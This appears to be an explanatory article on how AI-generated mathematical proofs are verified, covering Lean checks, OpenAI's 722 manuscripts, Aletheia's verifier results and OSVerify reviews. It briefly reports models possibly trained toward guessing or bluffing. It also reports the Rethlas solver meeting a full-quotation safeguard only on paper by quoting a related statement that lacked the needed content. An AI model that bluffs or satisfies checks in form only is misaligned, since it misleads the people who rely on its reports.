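The fourth check relies on independent checkers, as the theory recommends. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. All of them read an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

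Checking the proof did not require anyone to understand the argument. Alpöge admits to not understanding all of it, and wrote that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard also said no human fully understands it yet. Only the statement of the hypothesis needed expert judgment, and experts had already examined it. This is the clearest case so far of a sound verifier making up for an unreliable solver.

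The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was even simpler to check. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map has a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant (roughly, it stretches volume by the same factor everywhere), then another polynomial map can undo it. Working with Claude Fable 5, Alpöge found a three-dimensional map that meets this condition but sends different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Checking this requires calculating the determinant and putting two such points into the formula. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that somebody had already checked the result in Lean by the time he woke up.

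Buzzard also said in that July interview that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps in an argument with plausible but empty text. He expected this to change once the models worked with proof checkers, which reject such text. The Riemann proof came four months after the interview.

### Does the formal statement match?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI released a proof that their solutions can break down in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof passed Lean's check, but mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal one. Liu cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that raises this objection. The problem largely did not arise for the Riemann proof because its statement was already in the library.

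Formal checking has become much cheaper. John D. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from an old rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper would take

$$166 \times 40 \times 20 = 132{,}800 \text{ person-hours}.$$

OpenAI took 17 hours, which makes the new method about 7,800 times faster. But the factor of 20 is a guess, and the comparison is between human labour and elapsed time for what Liu describes as a large swarm of agents. If Cook's estimate is ten times too high, the new method would still be about 780 times faster. Cook now has AI write formal proofs to check small blog posts.

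A Lean library also covers only what people put in it. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof that solutions can break down without an outside force, which is the case that matters for the prize problem. The proof came with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but they had not released its numerical part when Liu wrote.

### When experts have to read the proof

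Other results depended on people to check them. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured an upper limit in 1946, and an OpenAI model disproved it in May using methods from a distant part of number theory. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that if a person had submitted the result to the field's leading journal, he would have recommended accepting it without hesitation, according to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026).

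This kind of checking can take nearly as much skill as solving the problem. After Alpöge posted the six-sphere manuscript, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago wrote a clearer account of the argument. He told Quanta Magazine, "I did all the computations necessary to convince myself that it's true." Few people could do this checking, and they can do it for only a few papers.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. They came from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

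Reports differ about who found the sign error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says that experts detected it. The three withdrawals out of 722 papers don't give an error rate, because nobody had read most of the manuscripts closely by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought that some of the proofs without Lean verification would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

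Buzzard looked at thirty of the manuscripts in number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A list of summaries alone ran to about 40 pages. Experts need a way to choose which manuscripts to read, and a model is the obvious candidate for screening them.

### Aletheia as a filter

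Google DeepMind had already tried this. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 problems that a database of Erdős's questions listed as open. One part of Aletheia writes a solution and another verifies it. A third revises it until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. The team could not have read answers to all 700 problems, so people looked only at those the verifier had passed:

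| Answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Passed by Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Clear enough for people to mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically right | 63 |
| Right, and an answer to the intended question | 13 |

Of the answers that people could mark, 31.5% were right, and 6.5% (13 answers) were right and also answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 solutions were already in the literature.

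The same system looks far better on other problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system answered 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems, and that human graders judged those answers 98.3% correct. On PhD-level exercises, the system answered fewer than 60% and got more than 82% of those right.

The formula for accepted answers implies that the solver's success rate could account for most of this difference. If 70 of the 700 Erdős answers were right, a verifier that accepted 90% of right answers and just under 22% of wrong ones would accept as many of each as the team found. If the solver were right 90% of the time, 97% of the answers accepted by the same verifier would be right. These rates are invented, and the verifier probably does make more mistakes on research problems.

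The other loss, from 63 answers to 13, came from how the problems were stated and interpreted, not from errors in logic. Aletheia had not received the database's definitions, so it often chose a legitimate but unintended meaning of a technical term. Some entries had also lost a condition in transcription, and one accurately copied a flawed formulation from a paper by Erdős. A proof checker would have accepted correct proofs of all these statements.

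A later system, described in *QED* (2026), had no false acceptances. Its verifier, based on GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects, and experts in each field also accepted all 17. The newer model may explain part of this, and the experts were collaborating with the team, which should make a misread question less likely. The sample is also small enough that, if one in ten accepted proofs were wrong, there would still be a 17% chance of seeing no errors. The result doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

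A separate verifier can help even when it uses the same model as the solver. The Aletheia team observed that their model found flaws it had missed while solving when it was given the finished answer without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet, but both would make checking the answer without the earlier reasoning more useful than checking it in the same conversation.

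### Twelve reviews and one error

Models also review research papers before people do. In October, Chi, Liu and Nie had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. They put an early draft through twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, none of which found an error. OSVerify, a reviewing system built on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places in the draft, and it suggested repairs.

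If each of the twelve rounds had an independent 20% chance of catching that error, all twelve would miss it only 7% of the time. So either each round's chance was lower, or the rounds tended to miss the same things. Either way, the twelve approvals were much weaker evidence than they seemed.

OSVerify splits the review into two jobs. One agent breaks the proof into pieces and proposes possible errors, as many as it can. Another takes each proposed error separately and decides whether it is real, and if so whether it is minor or substantial. The first can afford to be suspicious because the second removes false alarms. The developers compared this with simpler methods, using the same fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120B, for all of them. The table gives the share of flawed proofs that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones:

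| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, with extra training for the second agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means that the method could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting everything. First Proof, a set of problems from mathematicians' own current research, is the closest to real use. Even the best version accepted more than a third of the flawed proofs there. The set has only 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows just one wrongful rejection, and a single unlucky verdict could change the figures a lot.

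With stronger models, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the papers' main conclusions survived revision. Liu, who reports all these cases, co-authored the Manin paper and calls OSVerify one of "our" systems. The cases show that ordinary model review misses real errors in research papers, but without a count of the papers in which OSVerify missed something, it is unclear what proportion of errors it catches.

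### Small errors in long proofs

A verifier's false acceptances do more damage when later work builds on them. Danus, another system that Liu describes, has several agents prove small facts and add each one to a shared collection once a verifier approves it. In one five-day run on a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence, it collected 3,157 facts. The final proof used 499 of them. If each accepted fact had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, all 499 would be right 61% of the time. At 99% the chance falls below 1%. (Some errors would be harmless or easy to repair, so this is a pessimistic way to count.)

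Somebody already knew the answer in that run, which is not usually true of field evidence. The mathematician Ronnie Cheng had just proved the main results and delayed posting the paper so that Liu's group could test their systems. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress. Rethlas, a simpler system with one solver and one verifier, produced three drafts, and its verifier rejected all three. Danus then proved the results. The comparison covers only one problem, and Danus used far more computing time than the others.

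Citations are a weak point for all these systems. The Aletheia team found that search tools greatly reduced citations of invented papers, but subtler mistakes remained. In one answer, Aletheia attributed a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper that doesn't contain it.

Rethlas made a similar mistake because of one of its safeguards, which requires the solver to quote in full every outside theorem it uses. One proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Instead of reproducing the text, the solver quoted a related statement from an online survey that mentions the theorem. The quotation met the formal requirement but lacked the part the proof needed.

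### The time and skill that people need

For the Erdős problems, Feng and colleagues spent the most effort finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question, rather than judging whether the proof was correct. Their count of new autonomous solutions fell from nine to five as they did so. The first reviewers were mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant areas and who worked quickly, at the risk of some misjudgments. They left 27 candidates for a smaller group of experts, who consulted outsiders when they couldn't tell whether a result was new.

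Bad writing makes proofs harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts "AI garbage" ("basura de IA" in Infobae's Spanish) and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Another mathematician reported that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. When a proof is this unclear, an expert may spend hours on it without determining whether it is correct.

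Outside mathematics, people who check AI answers may not notice that they need help. The pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 23 people at a German campus about how they solve problems with AI. On the worst problem, participants' belief that the answer was correct exceeded its actual correctness by 80.8 percentage points. Their confidence in an answer also differed from their ability to verify it by up to 16.8 points. The researchers conclude that checking solutions now limits this kind of work more than producing them does. The study can't establish that, because each participant counts for more than four percentage points and there were no statistical tests. But it suggests that a final human check is not enough if the person can't tell a correct answer from one that is merely fluent.

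### What a proof checker can't score

A proof checker doesn't test whether a result is interesting, what the method is useful for, or what else follows from the result. There is some evidence that models do less well at judging these.

In one of Liu's cases, Rethlas had to prove or disprove that every Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial of a matroid has only real roots. It found a counterexample in just under five hours. Cheng and Liu then developed a general method from this example and interpreted it geometrically. They used the method to show that the coefficients of such a polynomial don't always rise to a single peak and then fall, which refutes both the original conjecture and a second one. Rethlas did not connect its construction to the second conjecture, but its prompt hadn't mentioned that conjecture, so this tests initiative more than ability.

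A case with a newer system, Pharos, suggests the opposite. Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch were working on two problems, one about networks of shortest paths and one about colliding particles. Bosch suggested that the two might share a framework. Given that hint, Pharos took at most an hour to write a manuscript that united them, including the definition that makes the framework work. According to the two mathematicians, Claude Fable 5.1 alone had failed to find such a definition. Pharos then improved the bounds, and Shelley and Bosch spent several days simplifying and clarifying the proof with Claude's help before posting it.
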